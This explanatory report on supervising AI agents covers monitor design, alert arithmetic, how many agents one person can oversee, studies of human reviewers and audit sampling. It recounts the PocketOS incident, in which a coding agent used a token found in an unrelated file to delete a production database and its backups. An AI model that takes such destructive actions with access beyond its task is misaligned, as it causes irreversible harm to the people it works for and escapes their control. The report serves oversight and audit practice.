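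In Baum's example of how a new model can cause this, a company lets a model act once its confidence reaches a set limit. In some cases the old version stayed just under the limit but the new version reaches it, so after the upgrade the system makes decisions it was never supposed to make. At the retailer, an upgrade like this would turn escalations into refusals without any change to the instructions.

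The problem may also come from outside the model. Agarwal, Amini and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Autonomously Build, Operate, and Use the Entire Data Stack?*, point out that a fault can appear in one layer of a system and have its cause in another. For example, the courier may have started sending the dispatch date instead of the delivery date, which makes every order look older. To check whether the model is the cause, the supervisor can run the same 200 past cases, with the same records, through both versions of it. She should run each case several times, since the agent's results vary. If the decisions match, the customers or the data have changed.

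### How automated monitors work

An automated monitor may apply fixed rules, statistical tests or an AI model. Most companies will want a combination, because each finds errors the others miss.

A rule checks an exact condition, such as whether the order number in the customer's email matches the one in the lookup. That rule would have caught the headphone refund. Rules take little compute and give the same result every time, and an auditor can read them. But somebody has to think of each one, usually after a case has gone wrong. The order-number rule would also raise an alert whenever a customer mistyped the number and the agent found the right order anyway.

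A statistical test compares a count with its usual range. If the retailer normally gets 60 complaints a week and they arrive independently, the weekly number will vary by about 8 (the square root of 60). An alert set three times that distance above 60, at about 84 complaints, would rarely go off by chance. Such a test can detect a problem that nobody anticipated, but it can't show which case caused the problem, and it needs enough cases for the pattern to stand out.

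An AI model can read the whole trace and judge whether the decision fits the returns policy. It might flag that a customer's photograph shows a different brand of headphones, a mismatch that no rule covers. It also makes mistakes, and each case it reads costs money.

A monitor built on the same model as the agent may share its errors. Suppose the policy counts the 30 days from delivery, but the refund agent's model tends to count them from the date of purchase. The monitor may make the same mistake and approve the resulting refusals. If it caught 90% of the errors in a test, the retailer would expect it to find 18 of the 20 wrong decisions. But if 12 of the 20 come from the shared misreading, it will miss all 12 and find about 7 of the other 8, so the test result would overstate how many of the agent's errors it catches.

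Using a monitor model from another company reduces this risk but does not remove it, since developers train many models on similar text. Giving the monitor different evidence may help more. If the monitor fetches the delivery date directly from the order system, it does not depend on what the agent looked up. For dates and sums, a plain rule is better than either model.

A monitor that only raises alerts leaves the action in place until someone responds. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes a design that both records and prevents actions. The company first sets limits, similar to the retailer's cap on refunds, by writing down in a form that software can read what the agents may do and where they must wait for a person. A layer of software between the agents and their tools then checks each relevant interaction against those limits and keeps a record for auditors.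 The two researchers, at the University of Toronto, have built a prototype of selected parts, which shows that the mechanism can run but not how well it would work in a busy company.

### Why most alerts are false

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alerts when errors are rare. Suppose the retailer's monitor catches 90% of wrong decisions and wrongly flags 2% of sound ones. Of the 20 wrong decisions in a month, it catches 18. Of the 19,980 sound decisions, it flags about 400. The supervisor receives 418 alerts, and only 18 of them, or 4%, are real. The general formula is:

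Share of alerts that are real = (catch rate × wrong cases) ÷ (catch rate × wrong cases + false-alarm rate × sound cases)

The sound cases outnumber the wrong ones 999 to 1, so the false-alarm rate affects the result far more than the catch rate does.

| Catch rate | False-alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share real | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 18 | 400 | 4% | 2 |
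| 100% | 2% | 20 | 400 | 5% | 0 |
| 90% | 0.2% | 18 | 40 | 31% | 2 |
| 60% | 0.2% | 12 | 40 | 23% | 8 |
| 90% | 0.02% | 18 | 4 | 82% | 2 |

Catching every error barely raises the share of alerts that are real, while cutting false alarms to a tenth raises it from 4% to 31%. The simplest way for the retailer to reduce false alarms is to have the monitor flag only the most suspicious cases, but it will then miss more errors, as in the row with a 60% catch rate. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does. It may well be worthwhile for $64 refunds, but a hospital checking doses would probably accept the 400 false alerts rather than miss more errors.

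A second check can also reduce the number of false alerts. If another monitor reads only the 418 flagged cases, catches 90% of the real errors and wrongly flags 5% of the sound cases, about 16 true alerts and 20 false ones remain, so 45% are real. This works only if the second monitor tends to make mistakes on different cases from the first. Two monitors built on the same model may raise the same false alarms.

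The monitor is useful even though only 4% of its alerts identify wrong decisions. With it, the supervisor finds one wrong decision in about every 23 cases she opens, compared with one in every 1,000 without it. But after twenty false alerts in a row, she may close the next one without reading it, and the time needed to review 418 cases makes that more likely.

The share of alerts that are real also depends on how often the agent makes wrong decisions. If a bad update raised its wrong decisions to 200 a month, the same monitor would produce 180 true alerts and 396 false ones, so 31% would be real. A supervisor who judged the monitor by that share would think it had improved in the month when the agent got much worse. She should also watch the total number of alerts, which would have risen from 418 to 576.

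### The PocketOS deletion

The refund agent's errors are small and frequent, so even a slow alert can prevent some of them. But on 24 April 2026, an agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, did nearly all its damage in one action. Cursor, a coding tool running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's main database and the backups stored with it, and the outage lasted more than 30 hours, according to Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026).

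The founder, Jer Crane, gives the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. Crane writes that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It found that a credential did not match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the firm that hosted PocketOS's data. This required an access token, a string of characters that works like a password, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed its holder to delete volumes. The volume held live data, and Railway's system deleted it without asking for confirmation.

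In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains on Railway's behalf that the request carried a valid token, so Railway's system treated it like any other automated job. Neither he nor Crane disputes that this token had access to the whole account. But Crane wrote that every Railway token had full authority, while Abdelwahab says that customers could have chosen tokens limited to one workspace or project. He concedes that the process did not make the choice obvious. Both have a stake in the dispute, since Crane had contacted lawyers and Railway wants developers to connect agents to its service.

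The clearest warnings existed before the agent started work. A token with far too much authority was in a file that the agent could read, and Railway's documentation stated that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". Crane's most recent backup elsewhere was three months old. An inventory of the agent's access might have brought these facts together, and someone could have fixed the problems before the agent started. But the inventory would have had to record what the token could actually do. Crane believed that the token managed web addresses, and an entry based on his belief would have looked harmless.

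The running agent produced several signals about its authority and conduct. It searched files outside its task, used a credential that nobody had given it for that purpose, and sent a command to delete a volume. The credential mismatch that came first would have been a poor basis for an alert, because developers see such errors all the time. Counting denied requests would not have helped either, because Railway accepted the request to delete the volume, which the token allowed.

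An alert to a person would almost certainly have come too late. Crane says the deletion request took nine seconds, while Aquino says the whole incident did. Either way, a person would have had only a few seconds to read the alert, understand it and stop the agent. Crane was watching at the time. He told Aquino that he began getting texts because systems were going down and wondered what had just happened. *AI agents behaving badly*, from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, also reports that he was monitoring the agent and could do nothing.

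Software could have acted in time if it had been able to block the agent as well as report it. A rule that paused the agent whenever it used an unfamiliar credential would have stopped it before the deletion, as would a requirement for approval before deleting a volume. The credential rule would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, but the approval requirement rarely would, because developers seldom need to delete a volume. PocketOS had given the agent written safety rules, but they did not stop it.

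After the incident, the agent apologised, listed the rules it had broken, and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test system. This apology, which Crane called a confession, is a stated reason like the one in the refund trace, and the model generated it in reply to an angry question. The record of the token and the command is much better evidence.

In ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe*, Aaron Rose of the security firm Check Point calls for every agent to have its own account, the fewest permissions it needs, a baseline of normal behaviour and a live audit trail. Narrow permissions could have prevented the deletion at PocketOS if the agent had also been unable to reach a token with broader permissions. A baseline and an audit trail would mainly have helped explain the deletion afterwards, unless they were connected to something that could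 stop the agent.

Railway later recovered the data and changed how deletion works. A volume deleted through its programming interface now remains recoverable for 48 hours, as was already true of volumes deleted through its website. An alert that arrives after a deletion can therefore be useful, although the agent is no more reliable. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes of the deletion, which was too late under the old system but would have left nearly two days to recover the volume under the new one. The retailer could similarly hold each refund for a day before the money leaves. Customers would wait a little longer, but the supervisor could cancel a wrong payment if she reached the alert in time.

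## How many agents one person can supervise

Whether the supervisor reaches an alert in time depends on what else needs her attention. In the early 2000s, researchers studied a similar problem in having one person direct several robots. Their calculations are a reasonable starting point for AI agents.

### The fan-out estimate

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, used the term "fan-out" for the number of robots one person can operate effectively at once. They estimated fan-out from neglect time, which is how long a robot keeps working acceptably while its operator ignores it, and interaction time, which is how long the operator needs to get the robot working acceptably again.

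Fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose an agent can work alone for 20 minutes and each intervention takes 4 minutes. The formula gives 20 ÷ 4 + 1 = 6 agents. After attending to one agent, the supervisor spends 4 minutes on each of the other five, 20 minutes in total, and returns to the first agent just as it needs another intervention.

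Olsen and Goodrich thought real operators would sometimes fall short of this number. An operator has to remember the state of every robot, so each interaction takes longer as the number of robots grows. The two times also affect each other. A robot that accepts very detailed instructions may work alone for longer, but writing those instructions may use up the time the operator gained.

Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, tested the idea with simulated robots that searched mazes. Eight people competed for prize money, each with 18 robots available. On average, each person kept 1.5 of the simplest robots moving, or 5.1 of the robots that could plan a route around obstacles. The researchers had first tried to measure neglect time by setting a robot going and timing how long it took to get stuck. This overestimated how long people would leave a robot alone, because people often stepped in early when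 they saw a dead end ahead or did not trust the robot. A company should therefore measure how long its supervisors leave an agent alone in practice, since a supervisor who distrusts an agent will check it more often than its record warrants.

### Queues and simultaneous alarms

The schedule for six agents has no slack. It works only if each agent needs help at the moment the supervisor finishes with the one before. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that a vehicle spends waiting for its operator:

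Fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each agent waits 6 minutes before its 4-minute intervention, the estimate falls from six agents to 20 ÷ 10 + 1 = 3.

Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most with military or flying experience, each supervise four simulated drones in two half-hour sessions. The time drones spent waiting for attention reduced the predicted number one person could supervise by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped. Queues accounted for little of the waiting. A drone waited 35 seconds on average when the operator was busy with another one, but 264 seconds when the operator had not noticed that it needed attention. Predicted capacity fell by 36% even in the most automated version, where the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. In another version, the software pointed out upcoming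 busy periods and recommended schedule changes, and operators became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they overlooked drones that needed them. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough.

Queues form even if the supervisor notices every request immediately. The table below uses a standard queueing model, originally developed for a mechanic looking after several machines. Agents work alone for an average of 20 minutes and interventions take an average of 4 minutes, with both times varying at random.

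| Agents | Share of her time spent intervening | Requests that arrive while she is busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32% | 17% | 0.7 minutes |
| 3 | 47% | 32% | 1.5 minutes |
| 4 | 60% | 47% | 2.6 minutes |
| 5 | 72% | 60% | 4.0 minutes |
| 6 | 81% | 72% | 5.7 minutes |

With six agents, each request waits longer for the supervisor than she takes to handle it. Cummings and Mitchell cite several earlier studies in which people who were busy more than 70% of the time performed much worse. A company that kept to that limit would give her four agents.

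The model also assumes that agents run into trouble independently. If the courier's website went down, all six agents might ask for help in the same minute, and the last would wait 20 minutes. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper on training robots, estimates that ten robots would take up between 8.5% and 30.8% of one operator's time, depending on the task. It extrapolates from tests of a single robot and warns that such averages put no limit on the number of simultaneous alerts or on waiting times. Designers still use the simpler fan-out formula. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of drone supervision, used it to choose fleet sizes.

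### Neglect time for a software agent

The robots in the maze stopped when they failed, so it was clear when their neglect time was over. The refund agent keeps paying when it is wrong, so its neglect time depends on how much money the retailer is willing to lose before somebody checks. At worst the agent could pay out $67,000 a day, or about $2,800 an hour. If the retailer can accept a loss of $10,000, it can leave the agent alone for about three and a half hours. Halving the $100 limit would double that time, so a supervisor can look after more agents if she sets lower limits.

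Benchmark results cannot replace this calculation. AI researchers often rate a model by its time horizon. A model with a ten-hour horizon completes half of the tasks that would take a person ten hours. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) points out that this is not the time an agent can safely be left unattended. An agent with a ten-hour horizon could still make a serious mistake in its first minute. The benchmark tasks are also comparatively clean, and many companies need a success rate far above 50%.

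Gartner's *How Agentic AI Is Reshaping Manager Oversight* advises human resources chiefs to look at a manager's headcount and also their "span of complexity", which includes how many agents the team uses, how autonomous they are and how closely their output is tied to business risk. The advice is sensible, since six agents that sort email may need less attention than one that pays refunds. But Gartner, which sells advice to such executives, gives no measured number of agents per person. It also reports that 75% of human resources chiefs say managers are more overwhelmed than ever, but this is an opinion about managers' work in general and doesn't show how much of the load comes from agents.

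### The work in 418 alerts

The retailer's monitor raises about 418 alerts a month, of which 18 are real errors. Reviewing all of them at five minutes each takes about 35 hours. A full-time employee works roughly 150 hours a month, so the alerts from one agent take up nearly a quarter of the supervisor's time. If she did nothing but review alerts and stayed below the 70% ceiling, she could cover three such agents.

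Escalations are the largest part of her other work. In April the agent escalated 10% of its 20,000 cases. At five minutes each, those 2,000 cases would take 167 hours, which is more than one person works in a month, so clerks would have to handle most of them. Alerts and escalations together would take about 200 hours, so this one agent needs more than one person to supervise it. Reading all 20,000 cases at the same rate would take about eight times as long.

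The supervisor could finish in 7 hours by spending one minute on each alert. But she might then not open the trace, the only place where the mistake in the headphone case was visible. If she recognised 9 of the 18 real errors among the alerts, the retailer would still record all 418 alerts as reviewed, but 11 of the month's 20 wrong decisions would stand, including the 2 that the monitor missed.

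A supervisor in a hurry can also reverse correct decisions. About 400 of the alerts concern cases that the agent decided correctly. If the supervisor reversed 5% of those, she would create 20 new errors, as many as the agent made.

### What people miss when they check agents

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured how often people find an agent's mistakes. They asked 36 people who knew some Python to complete six small tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it failed the automatic checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, passing the checks but breaking a less obvious requirement. The instructions said that the checks covered only basic functions.

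Participants found and fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, they still rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. A supervisor's confidence in an agent's work may therefore be very weak evidence that the work is correct. How thoroughly participants thought they had checked, compared with their own other tasks, was a better sign of whether they had caught the defect. The 16 participants who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough, on average, on the one they caught.

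Time mattered too, although the experiment can't show how much. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, but some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code. They were not typing for 62% of the time when they succeeded and 43% when they didn't, a large difference (1.29 standard deviations). They may have been reading or thinking, so a company that judged reviewers by their on-screen activity could reward the wrong ones.

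Knowledge of the work helped more than familiarity with AI. Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, while experience with agents made no detectable difference. Only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part, but the result suggests that a refund manager would make a better supervisor than an AI specialist who has never handled a refund.

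People who check an agent that browses the web have similar trouble. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an experimental Microsoft agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

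In the second study, participants judged finished answers using three types of summary of the agent's work. They recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps, 52% with a cited text, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks also varied with the type of summary, so the summaries may not account for the whole difference. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. This is a problem for supervisors who read traces, because a sensible sequence of steps can contain a wrong order number.

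These experiments measure over-reliance on agents quite directly, and research on other AI systems points the same way. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people and AI systems together did worse, on average, than one of them working alone. The evidence on declining vigilance is more mixed. Detection in the coding experiment rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, so participants did not tire in a way that hurt their results. But six tasks are a much shorter test than a month of alerts. Cummings and Mitchell note, from older work on automation, that people lose track of a situation when they are bored as well as when they are overloaded, so giving a supervisor fewer agents won't necessarily keep her alert.

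The coding researchers' only evidence of habitual approval is what people said about themselves. Before the experiment, the researchers interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One had examined the system's work at first and then decided, "I can offload this. Let it do it." Others described approving commands without examining them. These accounts make the habit believable but don't show how many errors people miss because of it.

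All these figures come from short tasks in which mistakes had no consequences for the participants. Dhanorkar and colleagues similarly criticise oversight research in general because most controlled studies use artificial checking tasks. A refund manager who is accountable for the money may be more careful than a volunteer, but she also has many more cases to read.

### Setting limits before the agent acts

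Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that faster or more careful review cannot solve the problem. Older ideas of human oversight assume that a system reaches a decision at an identifiable point, where a person can step in. An agent instead takes a series of small actions, most of which matter little individually. Having a person approve each one removes the benefit of using an agent, but a person who looks only at overall patterns will not see the harm until after it has happened.

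The refund agent fits this description. The trace of the headphone case has seven entries, so 20,000 cases a month would produce about 140,000 entries. The agent's mistake was looking up the wrong order, six seconds before it paid. That entry would have looked like any other lookup to someone watching the screen.

Baum and colleagues propose that the person responsible should do most of the work before and after the agent acts. She first writes down the rules, limits and values that apply, and when the agent must hand a case to a person. The agent works within these rules, and afterwards she inspects what it did and revises them. A manager delegates to an employee in much the same way, but an employee also picks up unwritten expectations from training and conversation. She has to write these down for an agent. The plan can fail if she leaves out something she cares about, the system translates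 her rules badly, the agent doesn't follow them, or she misses a violation when she inspects its work.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) puts more weight on supervision while the agent is running. Companies build agents to be flexible, so nobody can list every sequence of actions or every failure beforehand, and reviews of finished work also miss errors. Baum and colleagues also keep live intervention for the cases that their conditions single out, so the remaining dispute is about how well a person can choose those conditions in advance.

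A supervisor can prevent some harms without foreseeing their cause. The retailer's $100 limit blocks larger payments whatever leads the agent to attempt them, and a ban on deleting storage would have protected PocketOS. But a payment limit doesn't help customers whose valid claims the agent refuses. No simple rule separates wrong refusals from right ones, so someone still has to read a selection of refusals. Baum and colleagues make a philosophical argument and have not tested it in an experiment, so it is unknown how many errors such limits would prevent.

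Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, give both kinds of work a place in a wider framework, which came out of a 2025 research seminar. Three of the four people who wrote the philosophical paper also contributed to it. The framework defines human oversight as deliberate work, assigned to particular people who can both monitor a system and intervene. It divides this work into three layers:

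- Real-time oversight changes or stops single results before they do harm. At the retailer, a clerk holds back a suspicious payment.
- Systemic oversight corrects the system or the way people use it. The supervisor sees refusals rising over several weeks and rewrites the instructions.
- Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts. A compliance officer finds that some refusals breach consumer law and has them changed.

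One person can't easily do all three, because they require different knowledge and run on different timescales. How many agents one person can supervise therefore also depends on how many colleagues share the work.

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They describe three standards, from least to most demanding: a person can take over when the system fails, she detects its errors, and she and the system together do better than either would alone. The refund supervisor might meet the first standard by handling every escalation and still miss most of the 20 wrong decisions. She fails the third if she wrongly reverses more decisions than she corrects. Gaube and colleagues also warn of an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real means of doing so.

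### Testing the remedies

With fewer approval gates, the supervisor has fewer requests and more time for each. The drone experiment partly supports this. Predicted capacity fell least, by 36%, in the version where drones acted unless the operator objected, and most in the version that kept recommending changes. But operators in the more automated version still failed to notice some drones that needed their attention. The retailer could safely remove gates from refunds that it can cancel within a day, and keep them for payments it can't get back.

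Better displays save time more reliably than they prevent mistakes. When Olsen and Wood gave people a smaller view of the maze that they had to scroll, the effort of directing each robot rose by 25% to 46%. For their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new display based on the list of requirements and assumptions. Participants found errors faster, by 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy barely changed (0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent than before (0.85). These estimates are uncertain because there were only 12 participants, but they show a weakness in the fan-out formula. Faster review lowers interaction time, which raises the number of agents the formula gives for one supervisor, even if she misses as many errors as before.

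Rotation would give supervisors a rest from repetitive alerts, but each newcomer would need some time to learn the cases. The results on programming skill suggest that the retailer should rotate the work among people who know refunds well, because an inexperienced supervisor, even a rested one, might miss more than a tired expert.

Planted test cases are wrong decisions that the retailer hides among the alerts to test whether the supervisor finds them. The coding experiment gives some reason to think they would also keep her attentive. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people. If the effect is real, it fades quickly, so an occasional planted case would do little. Detection improved after participants saw their results from the first three tasks, but practice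 may also explain the improvement.

If the retailer added 20 planted errors to the month's 418 alerts, the supervisor would spend another 100 minutes on review, and the share of alerts that deserve action would rise from 4% to 9%. The software would have to stop planted cases from triggering real payments. If she caught 14 of the 20, her true detection rate could be anywhere from about 48% to 85%. After three months at the same rate, the range would narrow to between 58% and 80%. The choice of errors also matters, since detection in the coding experiment ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. The retailer should plant errors like those it has found in real cases, including wrong refusals. It could then give the supervisor a second agent and see whether her detection rate falls.

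## Continuous monitoring compared with auditing a sample afterwards

The refund manager and her automated monitor check the agent while it works. Internal auditors have usually examined a sample of finished cases afterwards and drawn a conclusion about the rest. How much of each kind of checking an agent needs depends partly on arithmetic.

### How a sampling audit works

An audit sample is a set of past cases that an auditor examines to draw a conclusion about the whole population of cases. External auditors in many countries follow International Standard on Auditing (ISA) 530 when they sample a company's records, and internal auditors use much the same method. ISA 530 requires every item in the population to have a chance of selection.

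At the retailer, the auditor first defines the population as all 20,000 decisions the agent made in April, so he needs a list that includes refusals. If he sampled from the payment records, which are easier to get, he would never see a customer whom the agent wrongly turned away. He also checks the list against the bank's record of refunds to make sure no payments are missing from it.

The auditor then decides what counts as an error and sets the tolerable error rate, which is the highest rate at which he would still conclude that the agent's work is under control. For routine controls, auditors often tolerate 5% or 10%. The auditor also chooses a confidence level, usually 90% or 95%.

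Next he picks cases at random and makes each decision again from the original records. He looks up the order, the delivery date and the returns policy himself, because rereading the agent's reasoning would not expose a mistake like the one in the headphone case. This might take ten minutes a case.

If the auditor finds no errors in 60 cases, he can state with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 4.9%, because at any higher rate a sample of 60 would be free of errors less than 5% of the time. Auditors often use samples of about this size. Their standard tables give 59 cases for a tolerable rate of 5% when they expect no errors.

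But 4.9% of 20,000 decisions is 980 a month. The auditor could truthfully report the same result about an agent that made almost fifty times as many errors as this one.

### The chance of finding a rare error

If a share p of the agent's decisions is wrong, a case drawn at random is right with probability 1 − p. The chance that n cases are all right is (1 − p)^n, provided that the population is much larger than the sample. Therefore:

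Chance of finding at least one error = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The refund agent decides one case in a thousand wrongly. The chance that a sample of 60 cases contains no errors is 0.999^60, or about 94%, so only about 6% of such samples contain one or more. An auditor who sampled 60 cases every month would need about 17 months, on average, to find the agent's first error.

| Cases in the sample | Chance of finding an error if 0.1% are wrong | If 1% are wrong | If 5% are wrong |
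|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6% | 45% | 95% |
| 300 | 26% | 95% | Over 99% |
| 1,000 | 63% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 3,000 | 95% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

At the agent's actual error rate of 0.1%, the auditor needs to check ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 cases, or about 3,000, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. The formula slightly overstates the number because it assumes an unlimited number of cases. When he draws from 20,000, each correct case he removes makes the next one slightly more likely to be wrong, so about 2,780 are enough. Checking them at ten minutes each would take one person about three months.

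Even then he would know little about how many errors there are. A sample of 2,780 would contain about three of the month's 20 errors. From those three he could conclude only that the total is probably between 6 and 60.

Whether a sample is enough depends on how much damage an error can do. Checking a sample of 60 takes little work and can show that the agent gets fewer than one case in ten wrong. For $64 refunds, the retailer may not need to know more. Sampling offers almost no protection against an error that happens once and does all its damage immediately, as the deletion at PocketOS did.

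### Why auditors tested an automated control only once

Auditors have often tested an automated control with a single case, because the same program will treat the next identical case the same way. To test the $100 cap in the payment system, for instance, an auditor attempts a $101 refund and sees whether the system rejects it. When people perform a check many times a day, audit firms often test 25 to 60 instances, because people get tired and forget.

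Standards for external auditors support this practice. The US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, explains why in AS 2201, its standard for auditing internal control over financial reporting. Entirely automated controls generally do not break down through human failure, so an auditor may use a "benchmarking" strategy. The auditor tests the control once and relies on that test in later years, after confirming each time that nobody has changed the program and that the company still controls access to it. Auditors who follow ISA 330 have long reasoned similarly that they may not need to test more instances of an automated control, because it should work consistently until someone changes the program or the data it uses.

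The refund agent does not behave consistently, even when nobody changes it. One successful test gives 95% confidence only that its error rate is below 95%, which is too weak a result to be useful. Testing a single difficult claim also takes many runs. If the agent gets the claim wrong in one run out of ten, a single test will miss the problem 90% of the time. The auditor would need 29 clean runs to state with 95% confidence that the agent fails on that claim less than 10% of the time, and would still know nothing about other claims.

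The agent also changes often. Its instructions had reached version 14 by the time of the headphone refund, and the retailer may move it to a new model. After either change, the earlier tests were done on an agent the retailer no longer uses. If the model changed halfway through the audit period, 60 clean cases might include only 30 from each version, and the auditor could then say only that each version's error rate was below about 9.5%. If the supplier updates the model without renaming it, the retailer's change records would not show the update, so the auditor may not know about it.

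The old convention still works for the ordinary software around the agent. One attempt to pay $101 tests the cap as well as it did before, provided that the agent has no other way to pay. A retailer that builds its most important limits into the payment system therefore leaves its auditors with less to sample.

### Who monitors and who audits

An auditor can test an agent's records throughout the year as well as sample them afterwards. The IIA's *Continuous Auditing and Monitoring*, a non-mandatory guide published in 2025, calls this year-round testing continuous auditing and assigns it to internal audit. Continuous monitoring is management's ongoing check that work and internal controls stay within set limits, and it is the responsibility of the first and second lines.

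Monitoring and auditing can use the same techniques. A script that compares the order number in each email with the one in the lookup is monitoring when the refund manager runs it, because she is checking work she is responsible for. It is auditing when internal audit runs it, because the auditor can use the result to tell the board whether her checks are good enough.

According to the IIA, the weaker management's monitoring is, the more continuous auditing the organisation needs. If the refund manager has no monitor, internal audit should test the refunds in detail. If she has a thorough one, the auditors can drop tests that duplicate it and examine whether it is reliable. They would look at the anomalies it found, what she did about them, whether her corrections lasted, and who can change the monitor. They would check who can change it because anyone who can raise a threshold can make alerts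 disappear without improving the agent.

This arrangement saves duplicated work, but it creates an awkward incentive because a manager who neglects monitoring gets more help from the auditors than one who does it well. The auditors can avoid this by reporting the lack of monitoring as a failing in itself, even if their own tests find few errors.

Auditors can run their tests periodically rather than in real time. The IIA suggests choosing the frequency according to the risk, the cycle of the business process, the time needed to set up the tools and how closely management already monitors the controls. Auditors might look for duplicate payments every day, test payroll every pay period and analyse purchase cards once a month. The IIA's guide is stricter about management's monitoring, with principles that include detecting control problems in real time. So the refund agent's manager needs an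 alert the same day, while the auditor could run his tests weekly.

The IIA expects automated controls to change infrequently and suggests that auditors check them whenever the IT department issues a release. This schedule suits agents poorly, because the refund manager can rewrite the agent's instructions at any time, perhaps without IT ever issuing a release. Her auditor should instead get a notice of every change to the agent's instructions, model or permissions, and repeat his tests after each one.

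Auditors sometimes develop a test and then hand it to management to run. The IIA accepts this but warns that auditors who become responsible for the monitoring may lose their independence and objectivity. The retailer's refund manager, rather than its auditor, should therefore set the alert thresholds and read the alerts each day.

Crowe's *AI-Enabled Continuous Monitoring and Continuous Auditing* (2026) places both continuous monitoring and continuous auditing inside internal audit. Crowe sells help with building such programmes. Its article is about audit teams that examine how companies detect financial crime, many of which still learn about problems at quarterly meetings. Crowe would give these teams a display, updated daily, of figures such as the number of alerts compliance staff receive and how the staff resolve them. The display would use the same measures that managers follow, so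 that auditors could form their own view.

This is consistent with the IIA's warning, because auditors can look at management's figures without becoming responsible for them. It would become a problem if the refund manager stopped reading her own alerts because she expected the auditors to call her.

### Continuous auditing since 1991

AT&T's internal auditors faced a similar problem with telephone bills, because the billing systems processed so many transactions, with so little paper, that an auditor who visited occasionally could see very little of what happened. In *The Continuous Audit of Online Systems* (1991), Vasarhelyi and Halper described a remedy called the Continuous Process Audit System, developed at AT&T Bell Laboratories. It collected figures from reports that the billing system already produced, displayed them to the auditor as a diagram of the billing process, compared them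 with expected values and raised an alarm when the difference was too large. The auditor could then investigate only the exceptions.

The system sorted alarms into four levels. The lowest covered faults in the audit system itself, and the second alerted operating managers to minor problems in their work. The third went to auditors, who might start a special audit, and the most serious went to top management as well. The same system therefore served both managers and auditors, whose work the IIA now tries to keep separate.

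In *Continuous monitoring of business process controls* (2006), Alles, Brennan and colleagues describe a pilot system they built for Siemens's internal IT auditors in the United States. The system had read-only access to the company's business software. They found that software could do more of the auditors' work than people had assumed, but the existing audit programme mixed tests that software could run with questions that needed judgement. The team had to separate the two before it could automate anything. It also considered it critical to prevent "alarm floods", and proposed ranking the alarms and sending each one to the person whose job it concerned.

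Internal auditors were slow to adopt continuous auditing. *The acceptance and adoption of continuous auditing by internal auditors* (Vasarhelyi, Alles and colleagues, 2012) places most of the nine leading internal audit departments it studied between traditional auditing and the first stage beyond it. Vasarhelyi is one of the best-known advocates of continuous auditing, so he had no reason to understate its progress. Departments with fewer resources were probably further behind.

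More recent advice suggests that some of the same difficulties remain. The IIA tells auditors to expect many flagged transactions early on, and mistakes in interpreting them when auditors do not know the business systems well. It advises spreading the introduction over two or more years, and expects the workload to fall as companies improve their controls and refine their tests. For the refund agent, these improvements will help only up to a point, because most alerts about very rare errors are false even when the monitor is good. Crowe argues that AI has now made continuous testing practical at scale, but gives no figures for errors found or false alerts.

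### Comparing the methods

The table applies the methods to the refund agent. It assumes that the auditor either examines 60 cases every quarter and reports a month after the quarter ends, or runs automated tests on every case once a week.

| | Sample afterwards | Continuous auditing | Continuous monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does it | Internal audit | Internal audit | The refund manager |
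| Coverage | 60 of 60,000 cases a quarter | Every recorded case, for errors that a test defines | Every recorded case, for errors that the monitor can recognise |
| Detection lag | About 75 days on average, if the sample includes the error | Usually a week or less, plus the time to investigate | Minutes until the alert, then however long the manager takes to read it |
| Cost | About 10 hours a quarter | Setting up data access and tests, then investigating exceptions | Software, plus about 35 hours a month to review alerts |
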